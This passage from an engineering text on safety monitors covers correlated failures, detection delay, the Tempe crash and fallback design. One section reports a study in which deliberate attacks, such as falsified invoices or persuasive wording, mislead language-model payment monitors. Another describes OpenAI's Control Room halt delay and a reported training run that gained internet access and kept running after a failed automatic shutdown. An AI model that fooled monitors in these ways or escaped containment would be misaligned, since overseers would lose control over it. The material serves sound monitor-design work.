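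Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. If we pick two programs at random and run both on a randomly chosen input, then

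$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The chance of a joint failure is the product of the two failure rates plus the variance of the difficulty. In the car example, the product is 4 in a million and the variance is 97 in a million. A variance can't be negative, so the average chance that two such programs fail together is at least the product, even if the programmers worked separately. It equals the product only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

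Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how varying difficulty affects a group of programs that decide by majority vote. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. When difficulty varies as in the example, achieving that rate takes 17 programs. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

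A controller and its monitor are not two programs from the same population, since they have different sensors and different tasks. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that people develop by different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and showed that such diversity lowers the probability of joint failure. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

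$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance can also be negative, in which case the controller and monitor fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose we replace the car's monitor with one that rain doesn't affect but that misses one obstacle in ten in tunnels, and that 10,000 of the million obstacles are in tunnels. The new monitor misses 1,990 obstacles in total, the same number as the original. The controller also misses only about 3 of these, whereas the original monitor left more than 30 times as many joint misses.

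### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

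Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all 323 of those tests.

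The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not equivalent on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, with an angle of zero or of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They didn't think the specification had caused the shared mistakes.

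They cautioned that the result comes from one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not conclude that having several versions is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different tools had written the two programs in different languages.

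Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the individual programs' failures came from one very poor program, which any two sound programs can outvote. Voting did not protect against the most common mistake, a wrong formula for the smallest circle around three points. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

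A monitor normally has a simpler task than the system it checks, so these ratios are not a reliable guide for a car. But the experiments do show that two systems don't necessarily fail independently just because separate teams built them.

### A better driver and a less useful monitor

Coverage can change even when the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed this on a simulated car with a top speed of 50 km/h. Its controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. Its monitor was a conventional program that used lidar to estimate the distance and closing speed of objects ahead and braked when the gap became too short.

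The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Normal traffic meant 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the simulated town. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each test had three steps:

1. The controller drove the route without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, and the researchers recorded the run.
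2. They replayed the run with the monitor switched on but unable to brake until two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car and avoided the danger by luck.
3. If the monitor then prevented the crash, they counted a success. Coverage was the share of crashes that it prevented.

| Training stage | Normal traffic: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
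|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, the same monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 at the first stage to 0.57 at the last. With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it.

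For example, over 1,000 km of driving in the heavier traffic, the controller alone would crash 690 times at stage 2. The monitor prevents about 517 of these crashes, leaving 173. At stage 5 the controller alone would crash 510 times, and the monitor prevents 306, leaving 204. The extra training removed more than 200 crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway and added about 30 that it could not prevent.

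Coverage can therefore fall even as the vehicle becomes safer. In normal traffic, the crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent fell from 228 per 1,000 km at stage 1 to 125 at stage 5. Coverage dropped because the preventable crashes fell even faster. The vehicle becomes less safe only if training produces more of the failures that the monitor misses.

Reusing an old coverage figure can make the car look safer than it is. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5 would predict 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The simulated car had 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part, which is far more work than assessing each on its own.

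The researchers also note that the car was immature and crashed every few kilometres, even at its best. They offer the numbers as proof that the effect exists and do not estimate how common it is in real vehicles. In their set-up, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. It raised a false alarm on at least one simulation step in 250, or at least once every 25 seconds at ten steps a second. A monitor that braked so often would be unusable on a road. The 18% is less certain than the fall in coverage, because each figure comes from at most 600 runs and the researchers give no margins of error. However, the stage 5 car with its monitor did worse than the stage 2 car at all four levels of traffic.

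Some kinds of training may make the problem worse. Phan and colleagues' rover learned from the commands that its decision module had rejected, and this kind of training removes the failures that a monitor already catches. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a controller on its monitor's alarms would further reduce the monitor's coverage, but they didn't test this.

### How many failures it takes to measure coverage

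The direct way to estimate coverage is to collect failures of the current controller and count how many the monitor averts. This requires many failures. Even if the monitor averts all of the first 100, its true coverage could be as low as 97%, at 95% confidence. A controller that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours would need a million hours of driving to produce 100 failures.

Developers can collect failures sooner from a simulator or from older versions of the controller. But older versions fail in a different mix of situations, as the simulated car did, and a simulator contains only the difficulties someone put into it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They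 also find the informal arguments for that assumption too weak to justify it.

Without good evidence, developers have to assume the worst case, as Littlewood and Rushby did for an imperfect backup. In the car in the rain example, the worst case is 1,990 joint misses in a million obstacles, but the true figure is 101, so developers have a strong reason to sort their tests by difficulty. If the car's developer had recorded the weather and measured both miss rates in the rain, they could have estimated the joint misses almost exactly from the rates in the table. This method works only for difficulties that somebody has thought to record.

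### Payment monitors that read the same evidence

An experimenter can control exactly what a payment monitor reads, which makes it easier to see why monitors fail together. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) built twelve monitors from four small language models. Each model served as three monitors: one read the supplier's invoice, one the company's record of the supplier, and one the supplier's web portal. An AI agent proposed a payment, and each monitor checked the payment against its source and approved or rejected it. Most of the main study's 6,560 cases included a deliberate attempt to mislead the monitors.

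The monitors failed together in two patterns. When an attack reliably led monitors to approve a fraud, those monitors all read the same source, regardless of which model they ran on. Wrong rejections depended on the model instead, with some models much easier to mislead than others, whatever source they read. A single attack could make up to ten of the twelve monitors reject a correct payment.

Several approvals from monitors that read the same invoice are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one approval. Zanolini tested a rule that ignores the number of votes and approves a payment only if the approving monitors have read at least two different sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes, which gave more weight to the more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%. Both let through about 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments,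 because an attack that misled the weaker models could often change the result.

Zanolini had registered this comparison in advance, along with a more ambitious prediction that failed. Let $M$ be the set of all monitors, $A$ any set that one attack can lead to approve a fraud, and $R$ any set that one attack can lead to reject a correct payment. A rule that never approves a fraud and never blocks a correct payment can exist only if

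$$A \cup R \neq M$$

for every such pair. One attack broke this condition. It made ten monitors reject correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. If the invoice were false, the same two could approve a fraud. The approvals would look identical in the two cases, so no rule could block the fraud and let the correct payment through. Zanolini accordingly reports a negative result for the twelve monitors.

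Adding a plain rule engine restored the condition. This short program compared the payment's details with the company's record of the supplier, so persuasive wording could not affect its decision. It kept approving correct payments under the attack that had broken the condition, so the approvals again came from two sources. With this thirteenth monitor, which was also part of the registered plan, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote count blocked 5.8%. The rule engine is still wrong whenever the company's record is wrong.

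More capable models still needed separate evidence. Zanolini also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on a sample of the cases, without registering a plan first. These models almost never rejected a payment because of misleading text, so with Opus and Astra the source rule had no advantage over a rule requiring any two of three approvals. But they too approved a fraud when the source they read had been falsified.

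Zanolini recommends giving monitors different records, withholding the agent's explanation of the payment from them, counting sources instead of votes, and including a monitor that cannot be persuaded. An attacker who falsifies two sources still defeats these measures, and two records that draw on the same database count as one source. If one source is false, a single stray approval can also let a fraud through. A stricter rule removed this weakness but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. The exact figures are specific to one artificial payment task, and Zanolini expects the results to carry over mainly to actions that can be checked against independent records, such as refunds or changes of bank details.

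### A checklist of shared causes

Since nobody can measure every joint failure, engineers also look for its causes in the design. These questions apply to any primary system and its monitor:

- Do they share a sensor, or a program that processes its readings? Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. A poor method of removing false spikes from one sensor's data caused it, and that piece of software had no independent backup. The car's camera and lidar are separate, but if both sit behind the same windscreen, one layer of dirt can affect both.
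- Did they learn from the same training data? If the monitor is also a neural network and neither it nor the controller has seen an overturned truck, both may miss one. Shared labels matter too, because a person who marks the images may overlook the same kind of object every time.
- Do they run on the same base model? Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models, mostly small or older ones, write programs for 224 problems. Voting among programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when the programs came from the same model. Failures coincided more on unusual inputs, and changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. A second copy of the primary system's model with a different prompt is therefore a weak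 monitor.
- Do they come from the same supplier, or from suppliers that buy the same part? Two products may use the same map or software library. Moving the work to another office probably won't help much, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce the faults behind joint failures.
- Do they follow the same specification? In Ron and colleagues' experiment, an ambiguous passage about angles led some programs to give wrong answers in borderline cases. If the specification for both the car's controller and its monitor mentions only obstacles on the planned path, neither will brake for a child who is running towards that path from the pavement.
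- Do they share a power supply? A drop in voltage could restart the controller and the monitor at the same moment, and the brakes need power too. Heat and vibration can have the same effect. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system that was supposed to survive the loss of any one.
- Do they take the time from the same clock? A monitor that works out an obstacle's speed from two successive distances will get it wrong if the clock is wrong. If a clock error makes a lidar reading look a tenth of a second newer than it is, the car at 50 km/h is 1.4 metres closer to the obstacle than the monitor calculates, which uses up nearly all of the 1.5 metres to spare in its 20-metre trigger.

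## Fitting detection and response into the time available

A monitor that never fails together with the car's controller is still useless if its alarm comes too late. Detection and fallback must both fit between the start of the danger and the harm.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, formalizes this idea as the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event it could lead to if no safety mechanism acts. Under the standard, the time needed to detect the fault plus the time needed to react to it must be shorter than this interval. Suppose a faulty sensor could cause a car to steer into the next lane within 0.4 seconds. A mechanism that detects the fault in 0.3 seconds and corrects the steering in another 0.2 is too slow, however reliable it is.

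ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A network that misses a pedestrian may be running exactly as its developers built it, so there may be no fault to measure the available time from. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. The calculation is the same if the time is measured from when the dangerous condition begins.

When a child steps out from between parked vans, the time available clearly starts at that moment. A white trailer may have stood across the street for an hour, so it is more useful to start counting when the car comes close enough for the monitor's sensor to detect the trailer reliably, since no response can begin before then. Sometimes nobody can observe the start. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, notes that an early mistake in perception or planning may become apparent only after the robot has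 touched something or has few ways left to recover. Part of the time available has then passed before a monitor has anything to detect.

### The car's budget, stage by stage

The examples so far gave the car at 50 km/h a delay of 0.3 seconds and brakes that slow it by 7.5 m/s². Those figures suit a dry road and a monitor that acts on a single lidar reading. A designer who wants a second reading before an emergency stop, and who can't count on a perfect road, might plan with 0.6 seconds and 6 m/s² instead. The response could then break down like this, with distances rounded:

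| Stage | What happens | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The lidar completes its next sweep of the road | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Confirmation | Another sweep shows the same obstacle | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Decision | The monitor checks the car's path and whether the controller is braking | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Communication | The command reaches the brake unit | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Fallback, first part | Pressure builds up in the brakes | 0.30 s | 4.2 m |
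| Fallback, second part | The car brakes to a standstill | 2.3 s | 16.1 m |

The car travels $13.9 \times 0.6 = 8.3$ metres before it starts to slow down, and another $13.9^2/(2 \times 6) = 16.1$ metres while braking. It needs 24.4 metres to stop, compared with 17 under the more favourable figures.

The times in the table must all be worst cases. On average the lidar will pick up a new obstacle halfway through its cycle, after 0.05 seconds, but an obstacle that appears just behind the sweeping beam goes undetected for the full 0.1 seconds. A time budget based on averages would be too short in about half of all cases. The brakes take up half of the 0.6 seconds, and a faster computer would not shorten that part.

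Waiting for a person adds far more distance. Suppose the monitor only sounds an alarm, and the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, roughly the average in studies of drivers taking over from automation. The car travels another 37.5 metres in that time, so it needs almost 62 metres to stop.

The times in the table may look wrong. At a steady speed, a car 24.4 metres from an obstacle would reach it in 1.8 seconds, yet the whole response takes 2.9. It fits because a braking car takes longer to reach the obstacle. Braking from speed $v$ at a deceleration of $b$ uses up a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, which the car would otherwise have covered in $v/(2b)$ seconds. Only that shorter time counts against the budget. If $T$ is the time to the collision at a steady speed and $\tau$ is the total delay before braking, the car can stop when

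$$\tau + \frac{v}{2b} \le T.$$

For the car at 50 km/h, $v/(2b)$ is 1.16 seconds, so with the 0.6-second delay it needs a budget of 1.76 seconds. The lidar monitor is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.75 metres high only within about 21 metres, which gives a budget of 1.5 seconds. The car could stop comfortably under the earlier assumptions, but it is now about a quarter of a second short.

### Moving the trigger back

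A graph can show whether the car still has room to stop, with the distance to the obstacle along the bottom and the car's speed up the side. A curve marks the distance needed for braking alone, rising from zero through 16.1 metres at 50 km/h and 64.3 metres at 100 km/h. To the right of the curve, the car can still stop in time if it brakes at once. A car that holds its speed moves left in a horizontal line, and once it crosses the curve it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes.

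If the monitor raised its alarm exactly on the curve, the car would keep moving left during the delay and would start to brake on the wrong side. The trigger therefore needs a second curve, farther to the right by the distance the car covers during the delay:

$$d_{trigger}(v) = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 50 km/h the second curve lies 8.3 metres to the right of the first. At 100 km/h the gap is 16.7 metres and the trigger distance is 81 metres. Engineers call this moving the boundary inward, because the alarm now sounds while the car is still some way inside the region from which it can recover.

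The 20-metre trigger used so far lies between the two curves. With the more cautious figures, the car would start braking 11.7 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 26 km/h. Moving the trigger to 25 metres prevents the collision with a tall trailer, which the lidar can detect from farther away, but not with an obstacle 0.75 metres high. The car has to drive at 45 km/h to stop for the low obstacle within 21 metres.

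The car's speed can also change during the delay, and the obstacle may be moving. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, points out that a robot and its surroundings keep moving while its computer works, so a target that was right when the sensors measured it can be out of date before the robot acts. A safe trigger has to allow for the worst of these changes. If the controller is accelerating the car at 2 m/s² when the obstacle appears, the car will be going faster by the time it brakes and will need 27.7 metres instead of 24.4. If the obstacle is a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s, the cyclist covers almost 15 metres before the car stops, and the trigger distance rises to about 39 metres.

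The general rule is easiest to write with sets. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can still succeed. The monitor must raise its alarm before the system leaves

$$R_\tau = \{x : \text{every state that } x \text{ can lead to within time } \tau \text{ is in } R\}.$$

The Simplex rule is the case where $\tau$ is one tick of the control clock. A longer delay or a less predictable world makes $R_\tau$ smaller. With enough of both, $R_\tau$ becomes empty, and the monitor would have to sound its alarm all the time.

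An early trigger also causes more false alarms in ordinary driving. The car ahead may be about to pull away, or a pedestrian may be about to reach the kerb, and many more of these harmless situations occur within 25 metres of a car than within 17. Adding a confirmation step reduces false alarms, but for every extra sweep the designer has to set the trigger 1.4 metres farther away, which brings some of the false alarms back.

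### Why fewer false alarms mean later alarms

Designers can use the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, to calculate how many readings a monitor must wait for to keep false alarms at a given rate.

Suppose the monitor watches a noisy number, such as the error in the controller's predictions of where nearby cars will be a moment later. Rescale it so that in normal operation it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that a problem with the controller raises the average to 1. After each reading $x_n$, the monitor updates a running score,

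$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold $h$.

In normal operation the score loses half a point per reading on average, so it keeps sinking back to zero. A chance run of high readings can push it up for a while. Once the average has shifted, the score gains half a point per reading and climbs steadily until it reaches the threshold. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, a threshold of $h = \ln A$ guarantees an average of at least $A$ readings between false alarms. The time it takes to detect the shift is then roughly

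$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln A}{0.5}.$$

For one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the threshold is 9.2 and the delay is about 18 readings. That threshold is cautious, since a value of about 7.4 still leaves roughly 10,000 readings between false alarms and shortens the delay to 15.

Eighteen readings take under two seconds in the car, where the monitor checks ten times a second, and 18 days in the clinic, where it receives one case a day. The same false-alarm rate per reading produces a false alarm every 17 minutes in the car and every 27 years in the clinic. That is stricter than any clinic needs, and one willing to accept a false alarm a year could detect the shift in about 12 days.

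The target worked out earlier for emergency braking was one needless stop in 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million checks. For that target, the formula gives a delay of 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, during which the car travels 48 metres. So a monitor can't base emergency braking on a signal this faint.

The monitor needs far fewer readings when the signal is stronger. If the problem shifts the average by $\delta$ standard deviations, the 0.5 in the formula becomes $\delta^2/2$. With a shift of five standard deviations, the monitor can meet the same target after one or two readings. It can therefore stop a car within the time available when a large object appears in the lidar's path, but it can only slow the car or call for an inspection when the controller's prediction errors rise slightly.

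Because the relationship is logarithmic, a tenfold reduction in false alarms takes fewer than five extra readings. But this depends on the readings being independent, and they aren't when the same cloud of steam shows up in every sweep of the lidar.

A different test would not remove the trade-off. Mathematicians have proved that, for a shift of known size, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case. A designer who wants earlier alarms has to accept more false ones, find a stronger signal or take readings more often.

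Hospitals are at a disadvantage on the last two counts. Suppose a new scanner doubles the error rate of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, from 5% to 10%, and the hospital keeps a cumulative sum of the errors. Each scan provides very little evidence of the change, because the software is still right nine times out of ten. If the hospital allows one false alarm per 10,000 scans, detecting the change takes about 446 scans. At 20 scans a day, that is 22 days, during which the software would make about 45 mistakes instead of 22.

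Even this assumes that somebody establishes the correct answer for every scan on the same day. If the software misses a small bleed and nobody else examines the scan, the hospital can count the mistake only when the patient comes back, if at all. The detection delay is then the 22 days plus the time it takes to learn the correct answers. A gradual drift would take even longer to detect, because the shift is small at first.

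### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Uber test car in Tempe had more than five seconds to detect the woman with the bicycle and respond. The NTSB's full accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains enough detail to work out how that time was used. The car was travelling at night on a dry, lit road, and the woman was crossing away from any crosswalk.

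| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
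| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, so it registered an emergency and began the one-second suppression of braking. When the suppression ended, the software sounded its alert and started a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h.

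Of the 5.6 seconds, 4.4 passed between the first detection and the emergency. The sensors had her in view throughout, but the software predicted her path wrongly, and its prediction depended on how it labeled her. It gave each kind of object a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it stood directly in the car's path. The design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software also kept discarding its tracking history, which a much simpler program could have used to work out that she was walking steadily across the road.

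By the time the software registered the emergency, it could no longer stop the car before the impact under its braking limits. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. From 72 km/h, a stop under those limits takes about 42 metres, so braking had to start 2.1 seconds before the impact. The software registered the emergency 0.9 seconds too late for that, and the suppression period then used up nearly all the remaining time.

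The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered about as much as the one-second suppression, which has received most of the blame. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. If it had started braking then under its normal limits, it would have reached the point of impact at about 56 km/h instead of 63. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the car would have reached that point at about 37 km/h, but either change alone would have made little difference.

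When the suppression ended, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and relied on the operator to intervene. The NTSB found that this design increased the risk, and Uber later changed the software to brake hard even when that can only make a crash less severe.

Engaging Uber's software had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have acted in time. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations, braking delayed the car enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at under 16 km/h. The result deserves some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car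 was also travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo designed the system to handle pedestrians.

The operator looked down at the centre console six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

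Someone watching the road has the whole five seconds to respond, but someone waiting for an alert has only the time left when it sounds. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned the same operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The software didn't sound an alert when the suppression began, and even that would have left her only 1.2 seconds.

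### When no monitor is fast enough

If the delays still exceed the budget after engineers have shortened all of them, the designer can make the monitor predict the danger earlier, so that the budget starts sooner. Uber did this after the crash. Its new software keeps an object's history when the label changes and allows for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software correctly classified the woman when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself, on the one crash that had prompted the redesign, so the result shows that the budget was long enough but is weak evidence of how the software would perform on other roads.

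Early predictions are also less certain. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within six metres after four seconds, so on a busy street many people could end up in the car's path. A car that made an emergency stop for each of them would make little progress. Early prediction therefore works best with a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator, and the monitor can save full braking for when the danger is clear.

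Slowing the primary system helps even when the monitor cannot predict the hazard. No monitor can detect a child who is still hidden behind a van. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car moving at 50 km/h, the car travels 8.3 metres during the 0.6-second delay and hits the child at about 47 km/h. At 28 km/h it can stop in time. The monitor could enforce that lower speed wherever parked vehicles line the street, and to do so it would need to detect only the vehicles.

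The gain is large because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. When Uber resumed testing, it cut its top speed from 45 mph to 25. Together with the new braking limits, this shortened the distance needed for an emergency stop from about 32 metres to 11, not counting any delay in the software. The same approach works for software that acts quickly. The company with the bill-paying agent can limit it to one payment every ten minutes, which is more than enough time for a monitor that needs a minute per invoice. However, these limits reduce performance on every occasion, including the vast majority on which nothing would have gone wrong.

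If the action can wait, a gate removes the time pressure, because a slow check then delays the action without causing harm. Gates matter most for AI systems that act through computers, where the delays can be very long by a car's standards. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any job that uses a model on the company's research computers. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and in 35 seconds the car at 50 km/h would travel 486 metres.

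*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains where the 35 seconds come from. OpenAI's monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. But this check uses a cache of earlier answers, so a job can continue briefly after its permission has lapsed. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

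The 35 seconds also start only once a person or a program has decided to stop the job. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to flag a training run that had gained internet access, the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Compared with those delays, a 35-second halt hardly matters. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving a system more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named owner who takes over if the problem escalates. The owner matters most when the automatic action fails, because otherwise no one is assigned to stop the system.

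Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model can do in the meantime. A model writing a draft in a closed test environment will produce some extra text. An agent that can make one payment of up to £1,000 every second could send £35,000 before the halt took effect, and a faster monitor would only reduce the loss. If the company's bank held each payment for 20 minutes before releasing it, a monitor that took 15 minutes to detect the fraud could still cancel every payment.

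## Choosing the fallback and what triggers it

A timely alarm helps only if the fallback is safer than letting the primary system carry on. Full braking is usually safer for the car at 50 km/h on a city street. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an automated insulin pump that switched off could leave a person with type 1 diabetes dangerously ill within hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot can also do harm by freezing while it is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot.

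### What each kind of fallback needs

Stopping is the easiest fallback to verify, but it needs working brakes and a place where a stationary machine is safe, which a motorway lane is not. An aircraft's closest equivalent is flying in circles, which is safe only while the fuel lasts, so a pilotless aircraft also needs a landing site within reach. The designer has to set aside energy for this. If a delivery drone sets off with just enough charge to finish its trip, it may have no fallback left when an alarm comes near the end.

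Slowing down keeps the primary system running, so a false alarm does less harm, but it doesn't remove the hazard and can create a new one. A car doing 40 km/h on a motorway is in danger from the traffic behind it, and an aeroplane that flies too slowly stalls.

A simpler fallback controller can keep the machine moving as long as it doesn't depend on the part that failed. For example, when glare blinds a car's camera, switching to a plain lane-following program doesn't help if that program uses the same camera to find the lane markings.

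The designer can also withdraw some of the primary system's permissions. The company's bill-paying agent could keep reading invoices while a person makes the payments, and a robot could stop using any skill that relies on a broken sensor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that engineers explicitly define the limits of such a reduced mode instead of treating it as normal operation with poorer performance. A restriction is most dangerous when it takes effect halfway through a task. If an agent has cancelled a hospital's old supply contract and then loses permission to sign the new one, the hospital has no supply contract.

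Where AI has replaced an older procedure, that procedure is often the obvious fallback. Dai and colleagues describe a system that decides how much stock to order. When deliveries slip or its orders begin to fluctuate, it reverts to a base-stock rule, which orders just enough to bring the stock back to a fixed level. The rule is easy to check, but somebody has to keep the level up to date, because an outdated one could empty the warehouse. Manual procedures also become harder to carry out when nobody uses them. After years of using software to sort its scans, a hospital may still have the old procedure on paper but too few people who can carry it out fast enough.

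Handing control to a person takes more preparation than any other fallback. The person has to learn what the system was doing, what went wrong, which actions are still possible and how much time is left. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends recording whether the person has actually taken control, since otherwise the system and the person may each wait for the other to act. Any handover therefore needs a second fallback in case nobody responds.

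### The minimal risk condition

Standards for automated vehicles call the end point of a fallback the minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016, the source of the industry's terms for driving automation, describes this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

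Under UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), which covers automated lane-keeping with a driver on board, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the request, and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, it would travel 139 metres during the ten seconds and another 24 while braking at that rate. That distance is fine when the car is nearing the end of the road on which it may drive itself, but too long when a collision is imminent, so the regulation has a separate emergency manoeuvre for that case.

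A stopped car may still be in a bad place, such as a traffic lane after a crash. Moving it to the kerb may be safer, but only if the software has correctly detected what is around and underneath the car.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

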